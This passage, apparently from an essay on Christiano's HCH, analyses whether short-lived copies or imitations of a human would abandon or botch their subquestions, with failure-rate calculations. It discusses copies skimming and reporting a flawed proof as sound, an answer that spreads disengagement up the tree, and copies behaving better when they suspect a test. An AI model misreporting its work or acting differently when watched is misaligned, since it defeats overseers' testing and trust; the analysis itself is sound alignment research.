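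Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. He expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, though much less than it would take to produce people who readily sacrifice themselves for their group. However, a commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion, points out that the people most willing to be copied with hardly any assurances would be egoists who don't identify with their copies. An egoist agrees easily because he expects someone else to do the work, but his copy is just as selfish and has to spend its hour on someone else's lemma.

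Designers should therefore ask Hugh what he would do if he woke up tomorrow as the copy, rather than whether he minds being copied. Karnofsky expects most people to imagine that conversation before going ahead. Hanson expected evolution to favor uploads that value life "even when life is hard or short" (*If Uploads Come First*, 1994), but someone who values a short life may not want to spend it working on a proof.

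Even a long retirement could leave a copy with a short time horizon. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's book, describes a bargain in which a copy may work for only a few minutes and then has a long retirement at a slower speed. According to Hanson, running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a copy at a thousandth of its working speed costs about a thousandth as much to run. But if the copy worked at ordinary human speed, a century of this retirement would feel like about five weeks, which is still a short horizon under SST. Giving the copy ten years of experience in that century would mean running it at a tenth of its working speed, which would cost a hundred times more than the slower retirement.

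### A machine that only imitates Hugh's answers

An emulated brain might wonder where it is and what happens next instead of working on its subquestion. Christiano's machine only has to return the answer Hugh would give, so this problem may not arise.

Suppose developers build the machine by training a program to predict what Hugh writes. For several months, Hugh comes to an office and answers questions, with up to an hour for each, always expecting to go home that evening. When the program later receives lemma Aa, it predicts what he would write about it. To do this well, it may have to represent something of his state of mind, but it would be the state of mind of someone who expects to go home that evening. The run will end when the program returns the proof, but the imitated Hugh doesn't believe that he will end, so SST gives no reason to expect his goals to change.

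The same is true of the perfect machine in Christiano's definition, because a Hugh with a question-answering machine is not about to vanish.

But Hugh knows how HCH works, so when a lemma arrives with no explanation, he may wonder whether he is the real Hugh or an imitation. If he answers one question in person for every 999 that the program answers, and he can't tell which kind of session he is in, he could reasonably put his chance of being real at 1 in 1,000. That might well disrupt his work.

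But the real Hugh would have this thought too, in his office, and it would affect his answers there. The developers could see the damage in their training examples before they ran any imitation. If Hugh worried for a day and then forgot about it, as most people probably would, an accurate imitation would mostly behave like Hugh after he had forgotten.

The reply is weaker when the imitation receives information that the real Hugh never did. For example, every question might come with a note saying, "You are copy 74, and we will delete you in an hour." If no such note appeared in the training sessions, the program has to predict how Hugh would react, and its prediction might be based more on novels about condemned men than on Hugh. Developers could solve this by leaving out the note or by giving the real Hugh the same note every day. He would soon learn to ignore it, and so would the program.

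Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate humans could wipe out humanity, and explain why they think each is mistaken. Even if they are right, a harmless imitation of Hugh could still return a careless proof.

So whether a copy would fear ending depends largely on which kind HCH would use. Such fear is a serious possibility for an emulated brain that knows its situation. A program trained on the answers of a man who goes home every night would mostly get it from a training mistake or from information the developers chose to add.

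### Whether proving a lemma counts as learning

Most lemmas are poor examples of a knowledge goal, because their benefit comes soon. Proving one is more like a nurse's ordinary shift than like taking a course, since the copy mainly uses mathematics that Hugh already knows to produce something another copy needs as soon as it is ready. If the copy cares about the one that is waiting, the relevant time horizon is the waiting copy's rather than its own.

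The work could even be emotionally meaningful, as help for someone or as a legacy, and a Hugh who loves mathematics would enjoy it anyway.

Some subquestions require more learning than others. When Christiano guessed that people with a day each could get as far as general relativity, the commenter who had asked him, cousin_it, replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. A copy that had to learn some calculus before starting on its question would have only the rest of the day to use what it learned. It would have good reason to skip the learning and try to manage with what it already knew. It might still be fully engaged, but its answer would be worse.

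The harder problem is that the copy may see no point in its work. Suppose its entire assignment is to show that if *n* is odd, then *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8. The copy can't tell whether this will help to design a medicine or settle a bet. It would be hard for the copy to feel that it is helping somebody without knowing who needs help or with what, and the design of factored cognition makes this lack of context likely.

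The copy may also suspect that its work is redundant. In the comments under Christiano's post, Vaniver mentions that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times because it is useful in many places. Those copies don't know about each other. Each proof is useful to the copy directly above, but a copy that imagines thousands of others writing the same proof is unlikely to think of its own as a legacy.

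Vaniver also suggests that Hugh could pass down the whole chain of questions that led to the present one. This would show the copy exactly what its lemma is for, but, like the numbers he proposed, it would also reveal that the reader is a copy, which could frighten it. A single true sentence, such as "I need this today to finish a proof about prime numbers," might provide most of the benefit with little of the harm, because it would tell the copy nothing about its own future.

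So "learning" is the wrong label for most of what a copy would do. The label fits best when a copy has to study an unfamiliar subject without knowing why.

### How much could change in an hour

No study shows how quickly a shorter horizon changes what people work on. In the experiments with imagined futures, people's choices about free time, teams or goals changed within minutes, but they could change their answers without giving anything up. In Hong Kong the change took up to ten months, and in women with cancer it may have taken years.

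A very short life also leaves little time for a copy's goals to change. Shulman suggests that emulations might agree to be deleted after a limited time so that their values don't drift apart. A copy starts with the goals Hugh had when he was copied, including whatever interest he had in the lemma, and lasts only an hour.

Sudden changes are also possible. A man who hears that his mother is in hospital stops work at once. But he stops because he can go to the hospital, and the copy has nowhere to go. Much of what dying people want to do is also urgent only because nobody else can do it for them. The copy doesn't need to write a will or make peace with anyone, since Hugh can do both tomorrow. It would still want to spend its own last hour on something it cares about. Despite that wish, it may keep to its assignment for at least a few minutes, as older adults did when researchers told them to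 focus on facts.

Even a strong distraction doesn't have to spoil the answer. Suppose checking a proof takes 40 minutes of attention and the copy has 60. It can spend 20 minutes thinking about Hugh's daughter and still finish, but if it spends 30, a quarter of the checking is left undone. The harm depends on how much spare time the copy has, so designers could allow more time than the task requires. This would use more computing, and it wouldn't help with a copy that had no intention of going back to the proof.

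### Three copies with the same proof

Suppose three copies of Hugh each have an hour to check the same four-page proof of lemma Aa. The proof is wrong because, on page 3, it divides by a number that is zero in one special case. A copy will find the mistake only by going through every line.

One copy believes it will die at the end of the hour. It spends the first 15 minutes in something like panic. It would like to talk to its daughter and can't, so it thinks about her, and perhaps starts a letter in the space meant for its answer. SST and simple fear are both reasons to expect trouble here. Yet this copy might also decide that checking the proof is the last good thing it can do for anyone, and go through the remaining pages with unusual care. The worst outcome would be to skim page 3 and report that the proof is sound. If it can report instead that it checked two pages and stopped, the copy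 above it loses an hour but doesn't build on a mistake.

Another copy sees the hour as one that it will forget. It thinks of itself as Hugh, who will be alive for another 40 years, so its time horizon in SST's sense is long and its goals should stay as they are. Most people with a long future can later use what they learn now, but this copy can't use anything it learns in this hour. Since exploring is worth less when there is no later chance to use the knowledge, the copy has little reason to learn a new technique for its own sake, but SST gives no reason to expect it to care less about learning. Either way it should want to find the mistake, because it expects to be the Hugh who needs the proof. It may be more likely to be lazy, though, because it won't remember it.

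The remaining copy treats the hour as ordinary work. It may imitate a Hugh who expects to go home, or it may know that it is a short-lived copy and not dwell on it. It gets bored on page 2, thinks about lunch, and is about as likely to find the mistake as Hugh would be on a normal day. If Hugh misses such mistakes one time in ten, that is the miss rate to compare the other two copies against.

All three have the same hour, the same skills and the same proof. Only the one that expects to die has much reason to put the proof aside, so the copy's view of its ending may matter more than the length of its life. That view could depend on how someone tells the copy about its situation. Hanson says a new copy might even need someone to tell it that it is the copy, and Karnofsky's company has a script for this.

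### From one copy to 111

A small risk for one copy can become a large one for a whole tree of copies. Suppose Hugh's question splits into 10 subquestions, and each of these splits into 10 more. With one copy at the top, 10 in the middle and 100 at the bottom, there are 111 copies. If each has a 1% chance of disengaging, whatever the others do, then:

chance that all 111 stay engaged = 0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33

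At least one copy disengages in about two out of three runs. If the risk for each copy fell to 1 in 1,000, all of them would stay engaged in about 89% of runs. In the tree with ten levels and 1.1 billion copies, a 1% risk would mean about 11 million disengaged copies in every run. Even a 50% chance that every copy stays engaged would require a risk per copy below about 1 in 1.6 billion.

So even a weak effect of a short horizon would matter. If it made one copy in a hundred give up, nearly every run of a large tree would have gaps, yet an experiment on a few hundred people could easily miss an effect of that size.

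If a copy returns nothing useful and says so, the copy above can ask again, so a gap doesn't have to ruin the final answer. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing, two in a row fail on the same question only once in 10,000 times, and all 111 questions get an engaged copy in about 99% of runs. Asking again works only if the copy above can recognize an unfinished answer, and it would accept a proof that looks complete but contains a mistake.

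However, copies of Hugh would not fail independently, because they share his memories, temperament and opinions about death. If two copies receive the same question in the same words, and the system adds no randomness, they will write the same answer. How this affects the risk depends on what makes them disengage. The table assumes that each copy disengages 1% of the time on average in every case, and that the copy above always notices.

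| What decides whether a copy disengages | All 111 engaged at the first attempt | All 111 questions covered after one repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, separately for each copy | 33% of runs | 99% of runs |
| The question: all copies of Hugh give up on the same 1% of questions | 33% | 33% |
| Hugh's state when he was copied: in 1% of runs, all copies give up | 99% | 99% |

When whether a copy stays with its subquestion depends on Hugh's state, 99% of runs have no gaps, but the other 1% produce no answer at all, and making more copies from the same recording of his brain doesn't help. Shulman's proposal to save an emulation's state regularly and make copies only from a moment of peak productivity could reduce this risk. A designer could choose a morning when Hugh was rested, interested and at peace with the idea of being a copy, and use that recording every time.

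Failures that depend on the question are harder to fix. If every copy of Hugh gives up on questions that are tedious and seem pointless, sending such a question to more copies of Hugh won't help. The copy that asked it would have to reword it, explain what it is for, split it differently or send it to a copy of someone else. Copies of different people would be less likely to all fail on the same questions, but they might disagree about what counts as a good answer.

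The difference between shared and separate failures also matters for doubts about the four premises. Someone might think there is a 1% chance that the whole argument is right and that copies of Hugh would abandon their work. That 1% applies to all the copies together, so there is a 99% chance that none of them abandons its work for this reason. Using the 1% in the formula as each copy's separate risk would wrongly imply that two runs in three would go wrong.

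Disengagement could also spread up the tree. Cousin_it worried that HCH might produce an answer that persuades whoever reads it to return the same answer. Christiano accepted that the definition allows more than one outcome if the questions don't reliably get smaller, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. A milder version could happen even in a tree that is sure to finish. Suppose a copy at the bottom returns a reminder that the reader will also be gone within the hour, instead of a proof. The copy above may have been working happily until it read this. Each copy in the middle reads ten answers, so one upset copy at the bottom can directly affect a copy whose work matters more.

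Designers could test for all this before relying on the system. Shulman suggests using psychological tests and staged situations to find out what an emulation is loyal to, and the results would apply to every later copy from the same recording. But rare failures take many trials to rule out. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, designers would need about 3,000 varied trials without a failure. To be as confident that none of the 1.1 billion copies in the tree would fail, they would need more trials than there are copies.

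Copies might also behave better because they suspected a test. Hanson expects ems in unusual situations to wonder whether they are in a simulation, and so to be especially loyal and reliable. If copies could tell tests from real work, the test results would be misleading. A copy that could never tell the difference would have the same reason to check page 3 carefully in both.
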